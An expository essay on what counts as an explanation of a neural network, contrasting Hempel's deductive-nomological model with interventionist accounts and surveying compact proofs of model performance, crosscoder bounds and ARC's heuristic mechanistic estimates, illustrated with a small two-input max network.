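# What counts as an explanation of a neural network: deriving its behaviour or showing what it depends on

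## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. A training procedure sets these numbers, starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them on one example after another until the outputs suit the task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. The people who trained the network have access to every number in it but may still be unable to say why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out why. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe it as a set of techniques for explaining a network's behaviour succinctly by reference to its internal representations and computations.

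Researchers disagree about what an explanation of a neural network's behaviour must achieve. Under one standard, it must give a derivation, an argument that reaches the behaviour from stated conditions such as the network's constants and its input. Under another, it must show covariation, which is how the behaviour changes when someone changes an input or a quantity inside the network. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other, even for a network with a single hidden unit.

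### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum of Six Numbers*, works with one of the simplest kinds of network, which alternates two operations. The first, an affine map, multiplies each incoming number by a constant, sums the results and adds another constant. The multipliers are called weights and the added constants are called biases, though "weights" often refers to both, as it does below. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Each hidden layer applies an affine map and then ReLU. After the last hidden layer, a final affine map gives the output.

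Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes an input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones. Here, an internal variable is any quantity that arises between input and output, either one activation or a function of several.

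The forward pass is the calculation that runs from the input through the layers to the output. Each step is arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights and the input can repeat the calculation and get the same output, without measurement error or missing data. For a language model, the output is a list of probabilities for the next piece of text. Separate software then picks a piece from the list, so the forward pass alone derives the probabilities but doesn't determine which piece is picked. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes the model from the system around it.

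Suppose a network f turns the input x into the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a step-by-step trace of the computation is a formal proof that f(x) = y. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that every network has one for every input, but they judge it typically a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had already made a similar complaint in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observed that they could define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, list all its weights after training and inspect any activation, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it worked. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write out a language model as one enormous composite function, but that the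 result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

According to Lillicrap and Kording, the trace mainly lacks compactness. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, and we understand the game through those rules. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go. When they wrote, researchers had not compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. Researchers have since found compact descriptions for parts of some networks. Hu and colleagues cite a circuit of a few interacting components that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a clause.

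Length is surely part of the problem with a trace that contains billions of multiplications, but if it were the only problem, nothing would be puzzling about a network small enough to hold in one's head.

### Network A

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = ReLU(a − b)

y = h + b

This network, which we will call network A, returns the larger of its two inputs. When a is larger than b, h equals a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise h is zero and the output is b. Myrisiotis uses the same identity, max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t), as the building block for networks that find the largest of several numbers. In network A, the input b also goes directly to the output through a skip connection, which bypasses the hidden layer. A strictly layered network would produce the same output but would need two more hidden units to carry b, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

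For the input (3, 5), the forward pass computes a − b = −2, so h = 0 and y = 0 + 5 = 5. This derivation is short and complete. We can compare it with a list of what happens when someone changes one thing at a time.

| Change, starting from a = 3, b = 5 | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 5 |
| Raise a to 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Raise a to 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Raise b to 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Lower b to 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Set h to 2, leave a and b alone | 2 | 7 |
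| Lower b to 1, hold h at 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers 3 and 5 both appear in the trace in the same way, but the table shows that the output depends on them differently. Changing a makes no difference as long as it does not exceed 5, whereas the output rises one for one with b. The output also depends on the hidden unit, even though h adds nothing to the sum at (3, 5), because setting h to 2 changes y to 7, which is not the larger of 3 and 5. Setting h in this way is an intervention, which means changing one variable from outside so that any effect on the outcome has to pass through that variable.

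The two rows in which b falls to 1 show that b affects y along two paths. Lowering b by 4 takes 4 off y along the direct path, but it also raises h from 0 to 2, which adds 2 back, so y ends at 3. If h is held at zero, y ends at 1 instead. Nobody could detect the second path from the single trace at (3, 5), because h contributes nothing there.

The trace does not answer what-if questions, which ask how the thing explained would differ if one of the conditions cited in the explanation were different. A shorter trace would not answer them either. A defender of derivation can reply that every row of the table comes from the same two equations, with either different numbers put in or one equation overridden, so anyone who has the equations has the table. That is true of network A, where anyone can see the pattern in the equations at a glance. Whether it holds in any useful sense for a network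 with billions of weights is disputed, but in either case the trace for one input does not contain the pattern.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

The idea that to explain something is to derive it is an old one in the philosophy of science, and its standard statement is Hempel and Oppenheim's *The Logic of Explanation* (1948). They call the sentence that describes what needs explaining the explanandum, and the set of sentences offered to account for it the explanans. Some sentences in the explanans state particular conditions and others state general laws. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column first drops, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and then climbs, because mercury expands more than glass. The particular conditions include the glass tube and the hot water, and the laws concern heat conduction and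 thermal expansion.

An adequate explanation on their view has to meet these conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction fails without it.
- The sentences of the explanans are true.

They add that the explanans must have empirical content, meaning that observation or experiment could test it, though they think the requirement of deduction already implies this when the explanandum describes an empirical phenomenon. They also require the explanans to be true, because if strong evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct until contrary evidence appeared and incorrect afterwards. They prefer to say that such an explanation was never correct.

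Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological (DN) model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with the position of Mars. The premises are Newton's laws of motion, his inverse square law of gravity, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of each. One can deduce from these where Mars will be on a later date. The deduction is valid and requires the laws, and it explains why Mars is there to the extent that the premises are true.

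Hempel held that a deduction gives understanding because it gives us grounds to expect the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises, known in time, could have been used to predict the event. They applied this test strictly. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails it, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

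The forward pass of network A fits this pattern closely. The fact to be explained is that y = 5. The particular conditions are a = 3 and b = 5, and the two equations, which hold for every input, play the role that the laws play in the case of Mars. One can object that the equations are not laws of nature, since they describe a single artefact and hold by definition. The arithmetic also has no empirical content until someone claims that an actual computer runs the network. A derivation of a network's behaviour must still be deductively valid and have true premises, but it uses the network's own equations in place of laws. If that substitution is accepted, the forward pass meets the expectation test better than almost anything in the natural sciences.

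### The flagpole and the birth control pills

Two well-known cases meet all the DN conditions but explain nothing. Both are objections to the claim that anything meeting those conditions is an explanation.

A flagpole casts a shadow on level ground. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow equals the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. But we can also use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle. That argument is equally valid and its premises are equally true, yet nobody thinks a pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher who wrote several of the main criticisms of Hempel, gave the natural diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.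 The DN conditions don't account for this direction of explanation.

The flagpole problem also arises in Network A. Given that y = 5 and h = 0, the equation y = h + b yields b = 5. The deduction is sound, but it would be odd to say that the input b was 5 because the output y was 5, since changing b changes y, while overwriting y leaves b at 5.

The other case comes from Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. The generalisation has no exceptions and arguably qualifies as a law, and the deduction depends on it. But the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A valid deduction can thus rest on a factor that makes no difference to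 the outcome, and the DN conditions do not rule this out.

An account of a network can easily have the same fault. Network A outputs b whenever a is an odd number smaller than b. This is true, and since 3 is odd and smaller than 5, it implies that y = 5, but whether a is odd makes no difference to the output. The ordinary trace has a milder form of the fault because it uses the exact value 3, when any number up to 5 would give the same output.

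Hempel replied that such problems are pragmatic, since the model admits some useless explanations but usefulness is not a matter for philosophical analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* grants that the reply is cogent, but reports that virtually all later attempts to improve on Hempel's theory accepted the criticisms as legitimate. It is less settled whether the criticisms show that derivation is necessary but needs a further ingredient to secure direction and relevance, or that explanation was never a matter of derivation at all. Some philosophers draw the second conclusion from everyday cases such as Michael Scriven's, in which a knee hits a desk and an inkwell tips over. "My knee knocked it" seems to explain the spill without any law or deduction, although Hempel held that anyone who gives such an explanation states or implies that one thing caused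 another, and so tacitly claims that there is a law.

Salmon later supported this point by imagining a being that knows every law and every initial condition and so predicts everything perfectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that this being would still lack scientific understanding, because it would have no concept of causal relevance or causal direction. A person with a neural network's weights and a fast computer is in much the same position with that network. The thought experiment distinguishes perfect prediction from knowing which conditions matter, but it is not decisive, since a being that can compute the future from the actual conditions can presumably also compute it from altered ones.

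On the rival standard, an explanation must show how the thing being explained would have been different if some condition cited in the explanation had been different. James Woodward's version, the best known, tests this by intervention. The pole explains the shadow because changing the pole changes the shadow, but the pills don't explain the outcome because it would have been the same if they had been stopped.

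Much of the interpretability literature leans towards this second standard. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) hold that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations, which describe how a phenomenon arises from organised causal interactions among parts. They say a key virtue of such explanations is clarifying how one might change or control the phenomenon. This seems to describe correctly what many researchers want, but it does not by itself show that a derivation could not supply the same thing.

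### One output, average performance and general capacity

We have to say what an explanation is meant to explain before we can ask whether it succeeds. Hu and colleagues urge researchers to specify the explanandum (the thing to be explained) precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture. Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism typically begins by identifying and characterising the phenomenon. Researchers who study neural networks often use the word "behaviour" for three different explananda.

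The behaviour to be explained can be a single output, such as network A returning 5 on the input (3, 5). It can also be average performance over a distribution, which is a specified way of drawing inputs. When a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean output of network A is 2/3, with 1/2 coming from b and 1/6 from h. Or it can be a general capacity, here that the network returns the larger of any two numbers.

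A crippled version of the network shows how these differ. If we delete the hidden unit, the network becomes y = b. On the input (3, 5) it still returns 5, and for the same reason: b was 5 and passed straight to the output. If a is drawn from between 0 and 5 and b from between 5 and 10, the crippled network always returns the larger number, so its average performance matches network A's exactly. On the uniform distribution it is right only half the time. It has no capacity to find the larger of two numbers. An account of network A's single output, or of its performance on the lopsided distribution, could therefore be entirely correct without mentioning h, but an account of its capacity must include h.

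Each explanandum has a precedent in the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished explaining particular events from explaining general laws, as when Newton's laws and the earth's mass and radius yield Galileo's law of falling bodies. For averages, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case in radioactive decay, where one may hold that quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom decays but not why a particular atom decayed. A network's forward pass involves no such chance, but an average still does not determine single outputs, since the mean of 2/3 is compatible with any individual output between 0 and 1.

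Part of the original puzzle comes from a mismatch between explaining a single output and explaining a capacity. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, interpretability aims to explain generalisation, which is how a network handles data it did not meet in training. That is much closer to a capacity than to a single output. Someone who asks how a network recognises cats and receives the trace for one photograph learns exactly how the network computed that one output, but not how it recognises cats in general. The mismatch does not account for the whole puzzle, because even when only the output at (3, 5) is to be explained, the trace does not show that b mattered in a way that a did not.

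With large models, the common mistake is to treat average performance as a capacity, because researchers usually measure performance on a fixed set of test questions and then describe the result as an ability. Millière and Buckner recount an early example. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, standard tests of whether a subject understands that other people can hold false beliefs, and found that it performed about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tests that left the required inference the same, and performance fell sharply. Someone could still try to explain GPT-3's score on the standard questions, perhaps by the presence of similar questions in its training data. But explaining a general ability to reason about other minds would have required evidence that GPT-3 had one.

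## The case for derivation: proofs about a network's behaviour

The case for derivation starts from the link between understanding and expectation. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this link with something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and then shrank back inside. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. Given these facts and the gas laws, the behaviour of the bubbles "was to be expected", and Hempel held that the explanation lets us understand it in this sense.

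Hempel also distinguished asking why something is so from asking what grounds there are for believing it. He claimed that an adequate explanation of why something is so always supplies potential grounds for believing it. It is less plausible that grounds for believing something always explain why it is so, as the flagpole case shows.

A trained network suits Hempel's ideal unusually well because its equations, weights and input are all known exactly. In most sciences, the laws are conjectures and the initial conditions are measured with some error.

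### A derivation for every output

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use this fact to argue that neural networks are already explainable. They were answering a claim they attribute to Andrés Páez, that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible. Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. In clinical use, it matched expert assessments 90% of the time.

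Erasmus and colleagues' DN explanation of one classification lists the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The classification follows deductively, with the weights and the rule serving as law-like premises. The explanation also includes the output value as a premise. This is best left out, because the weights and the image are enough to derive it, and including it would let the conclusion follow without any law.

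Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. On that view, a deduction with millions of premises can still explain a network's behaviour. Their example is a steel bearing that moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet close to it. We can replace the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals with several more detailed laws that together imply it. The deduction becomes harder to follow but is still a valid deduction from laws. They accept that complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the audience, and they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

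This argument is sound if the DN conditions are sufficient for explanation, but the flagpole and birth control pill examples give us reason to doubt that they are. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation much worse, but deny that they stop it from being an explanation. They add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in this way. They seem to conclude this too quickly, because even the trace of network A contains a detail that makes no difference to the output, and the trace of a large network presumably contains many.

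Their argument also gives no reason to prefer one valid derivation to another, although a researcher who already has the weights is surely looking for a better one. A group led by Jason Gross has proposed a way to measure how much better one derivation is than another.

### What a compact proof establishes

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, change what the derivation is about. They derive a guarantee about a network's average performance, where a forward pass derives a single output. Let M be the network, t an input, l the correct answer for that input and f a score. Their theorems have the form

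E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where E is the average over a specified distribution of inputs and b is a number. In their experiments the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input is equally likely, so the theorem states that the network's accuracy is at least b.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true average score. Gross and colleagues run the program on a particular network's weights to get a bound for that network. The record of that run and the general argument together form the proof. Because the argument is short compared with the run, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The argument is about real numbers, but computers round them, and Gross and colleagues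 leave this gap open.

There are two trivial ways to prove a theorem of this form. One is to assert that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work but is vacuous because it holds for any network. The other is brute force, where the program tries every possible input and reports the exact accuracy. Brute force gives the tightest possible bound and the longest proof, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. In the interesting proofs between these extremes, the program skips most inputs because the prover knows something about the network that makes checking them unnecessary.

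The prover rarely understands the whole network, so the proof has to allow for the unexplained parts. Researchers often test an account of a network by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. If performance holds up, they conclude that the component mattered little. A proof needs a stricter method, so Gross and colleagues assume that each unexplained part takes whatever values would damage performance most, which they call "pessimal ablation". If the network would still answer correctly under this ablation, it answers correctly whatever the unexplained parts do.

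For example, we can add an unexplained term e to network A, so that y = h + b + e, with whole-number inputs and the output rounded to the nearest whole number. If we know only that e is always between -0.2 and 0.2, we can still prove that the rounded output is always correct by assuming the worst case.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers whose task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model the tokens are pieces of text, but here they were the four numbers. An attention head mixes information from different positions in the sequence, giving each position a weight that depends on the tokens. These transformers had one layer, one attention head and no ReLU units. They gave each of the 64 possible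 answers a score and output the answer with the highest score.

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because longer ones would have made brute force infeasible. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points (seeds), each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks reached an average accuracy of 0.9992.

They then worked out how one of the networks solves the task and checked that this explanation fitted the other networks. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and this hardly depends on which number comes last in the sequence. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, meaning that each number adds more to its own score than to any other number's. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers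 in the sequence are that small. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is very short. The proofs test how much of the network's accuracy it can guarantee.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

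Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. One is brute force, one is a "cubic" proof, and the other 100 are variants of a "sub-cubic" proof. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how quickly the computation grows with vocabulary size, which is 64 here.

The cubic proof relies on a property of one-layer attention-only transformers. The network is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that has the same largest number and the same last number and contains at most one other number from the original. The program therefore has to check at most three different numbers at a time, however long the sequence is. It also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because order barely matters.

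The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention rises steadily with a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers that are well below the largest and check only the worst of them. When another number is too close to the largest for this to work, the proof counts the network as wrong, although it is usually right.

The results below are averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two.

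| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified to one dominant pattern | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" step | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantees are lower only because the proofs establish less of that accuracy.

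The last row shows how much a single fact about a network can improve a proof. Suppose y is either 0 or 1, one part of a network contributes 10y to a total, and another contributes −10y plus a little noise. The total is always close to zero. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, so its lower bound on the total is about −10. The "mean+diff" step moves the predictable part of the second contribution into the first before taking the worst case, so the two terms cancel and only the noise is left. In the sub-cubic proof, this roughly doubles the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

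The advantage of proofs over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. This is the best evidence in their work that reasoning about a network can replace checking it on every input, because checking every input was infeasible here.

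### What the length of a proof measures

A proof that uses no knowledge of how a network works has to check every case, and skipping any case requires a reason. Gross and colleagues therefore regard a short proof with a tight bound as evidence of understanding. To test this connection, they measured understanding separately, by the number of unexplained dimensions. This is how many free numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the network has the structure the proof relies on.

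We can reproduce the brute-force figure by assuming we know nothing about the network. It could then be any function that gives 64 scores to each of 64^4 sequences, and specifying such a function takes 64^5, or 2^30, numbers. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network's scores come from three 64-by-64 tables and two much smaller ones, which together have 12,800 entries, close to 2^14.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but it deserves limited weight because both measures partly count how much the program has to go through case by case. Their close reading of individual proofs is more persuasive. They could not shorten the part about copying. They knew that the network copies, but not how it copies 64 numbers using internal lists of only 32 values, so they had to compute the whole table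 that governs copying. In a proof that worked, replacing the path that bypasses the attention head with its average hardly changed the bound, so that path can hardly depend on the last number in the sequence.

A more accurate understanding of the network also helps to tighten the bound. Several sub-cubic proofs assume that the table of attention scores has a single dominant pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. Across the 151 networks, the bounds tended to be tighter where this assumption was closer to the truth, even among proofs of the same length.

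Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that uses more understanding compresses the network more, and compression usually loses some information. Within one type of proof, a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter bound, but the types that compress most have much looser bounds overall.

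The shortest proofs may owe only part of their brevity to knowledge of this particular network. The largest saving, from 2^47 operations to 2^25, comes mainly from a property that all one-layer attention-only transformers share, whatever they have learned. Knowing the algorithm these networks learned helps mostly with the later, much smaller saving, where the guarantee also drops from 95% to 70%. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The experiment therefore shows that understanding can shorten a proof, but not that every short proof reflects an understanding of what a network has learned.

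### How small errors compound

Worst-case ablation works well with one small unexplained term but much less well with several. Suppose the modified network A had three unexplained terms, each no larger than 0.2 in either direction. They might cancel on every input, so that the network never made a mistake. But a proof that doesn't show that they cancel has to allow for a total error of 0.6, which is enough to make the output round incorrectly. The guaranteed accuracy falls from 100% to zero, even though the network may be as accurate as before.

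In a real network the parts are also multiplied together, which makes the problem worse. The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' transformers come from multiplying several tables of weights. Multiplying the tables first and then approximating the result by its dominant pattern gives only a small error, because the second most important pattern is on average about 620 times weaker than the first.

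Multiplying the tables out takes a lot of computation, however, and a shorter proof would approximate each table separately and then combine the approximations. With four tables, each written as a simple part plus an error, the product has 16 terms, and 15 of them contain at least one error. The provers cannot rule out that these 15 terms add up in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues assumed this worst case, the estimated error in the attention scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

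Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless". They suspect that in many cases there is no short reason, of a kind a person could understand, why noise in one part of a network doesn't build up in the next. If they are right, cleverness alone won't overcome the obstacle. A network could be reliable because many small errors happen to cancel, and a proof of its reliability might then have to be nearly as long as a direct check of the errors. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which means giving up the demand for proof.

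This result is awkward for Hempel's ideal, because we may understand a network's algorithm fully and still be unable to deduce, in any reasonable number of steps, that the network will perform as it does. Gross and colleagues would say that this understanding has gaps, because it does not account for the noise. Someone who wanted to know only the algorithm could reply that their question was not about the noise.

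### Later proofs

Later work has extended the method to networks with ReLU units. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They found that the ReLU units carry out a kind of numerical integration, and used this to bound the network's error without checking every input.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to settle a disagreement between two explanations of the same kind of network. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the one that results from performing both. One earlier study had concluded that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them, and another that they sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that send a given object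 to a given place.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both studies had missed. The weights are built from small sets of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. If a network fitted this description exactly, the score for a proposed answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the correct one, whatever the input pair. A single forward pass would then show whether the network was right on all 14,400 pairs.

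Real networks fit the description only approximately, so the proof proceeds in these steps:

1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its score for the correct answer beats its score for any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input pair as correct only if the lead in step 2 is larger than the possible departure in step 3.

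Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 trained networks. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them, in about a third of the time that brute force takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. On examining the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. A proof based on the earlier explanation in terms of families gave an accuracy bound of 0% in every case.

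Wu and colleagues also compared proofs with interventions. The researchers who proposed the families explanation had tested it by altering the network's internal activations, and the results seemed compatible with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction. In this case, they could tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one with proofs but not with interventions.

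Wu and colleagues point out that a loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one. The families explanation contains correct observations about the weights, even though the proof based on it guarantees nothing. Someone also has to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and a needlessly pessimistic step can make the bound too loose to be useful.

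This work does little to ease the problem of compounding errors. Errors have little chance to build up in a network with one hidden layer, and even there half the networks received no guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows the problem in full, though it addresses a different weakness of the method, that a person has to write every proof by hand. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network trained to describe the activations in many layers of another network at once, as combinations of a few features from a shared list. In principle, a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

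The procedure tracks the difference between the network's actual activations and the crosscoder's description of them. If ε is the largest possible difference after one layer, the largest possible difference after the next is

Kε + δ

where δ is the new error that the next layer introduces and K is the greatest factor by which that layer can magnify an existing difference. Even modest values lead to trouble. If K is 2 and every layer introduces an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. The actual error may be far smaller, since a layer does not usually magnify every difference by the greatest possible factor.

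Part of δ arises because several features act on the same unit at once, and a unit's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to each feature. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to reduce this part by penalising such overlaps during the crosscoder's training. The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the total feature strength at a unit from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the activations essentially as well as before. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of ReLU units but remain vacuous for the whole model. Automation may therefore save the labour of writing proofs, but it has not yet stopped the errors from compounding.

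Another way to get a guarantee for a larger network is to prove a narrower claim. Researchers usually identify a mechanism by examining single inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for proving that a mechanism seen on one input persists when the numbers encoding that input change by up to a fixed amount. The method works on pretrained transformers, which are far larger than the networks in Gross and colleagues' experiments. Each guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so it explains more than a single output but much less than average performance over all inputs.

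## Derivation by estimate instead of proof

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches theoretical methods of keeping AI systems safe, has built its programme around such estimates. ARC supported the work on compact proofs, but in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside it, ARC argues that provable guarantees are an unworkable long-term goal for large networks.

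### Why ARC gave up proof

A proof about a network has to cover every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC sees this as a case of a more general difficulty in proving that something lacks structure. Each digit seems to turn up in π about one time in ten, apparently because the digits follow no relevant pattern, but nobody has been able to prove it. The outputs of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, raise the same problem.

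ARC therefore assumes by default that there is no structure, makes a best guess from whatever structure someone has pointed out, and revises the guess if someone points out more. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation. For π, the default is to treat the digits as random, so the best guess for the share of zeros is 1/10. Unlike a valid proof, this reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusion.

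The worst-case proof guaranteed nothing for the version of network A with three unexplained terms, each between −0.2 and 0.2. We can still estimate its accuracy by treating the terms as independent and uniformly distributed over their range. The output rounds wrongly when their sum exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, which happens only about 0.5% of the time, so we estimate the accuracy at 99.5%. If someone later shows that the three terms are always equal, the output rounds wrongly whenever each term exceeds 1/6 in magnitude. That happens a sixth of the time, so the estimate falls to 83%.

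Interpretability researchers already reason this way. ARC gives the example of a vision network in which a unit that detects curves feeds a similar unit in a later layer. A proof that the first unit drives the second would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the first one's contribution. Researchers instead assume there is no such unit until someone finds one. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number. It roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

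A wrong default gives a wrong estimate without any warning. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, so how far an estimate can be trusted depends on how thorough that search was.

### Deductive and inductive estimates

ARC now prefers the term "mechanistic estimate" for the number that such reasoning produces. In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, ARC proposes that an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss. The loss, which training minimises, measures how badly the model does its task. ARC often estimates accuracy instead, because the two are closely related.

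The usual way to estimate a network's average performance is to run it on random inputs and average the results. This method is inductive, because it assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A mechanistic estimate has to be deduced from the network's structure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes a string of n bits. A rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling puts the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because a hundred outputs are known to be 1 and nothing known about the function's structure connects them to the other outputs. For 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

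This seems perverse as a prediction, since after a hundred 1s anyone would expect another. ARC replies that sampling shows only that there is some reason for the result, not what the reason is. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation. This is close to Hempel's distinction between asking why something is so and asking what grounds there are for believing it, since the hundred outputs are excellent grounds for expecting a 1 but don't explain why the function returns it.

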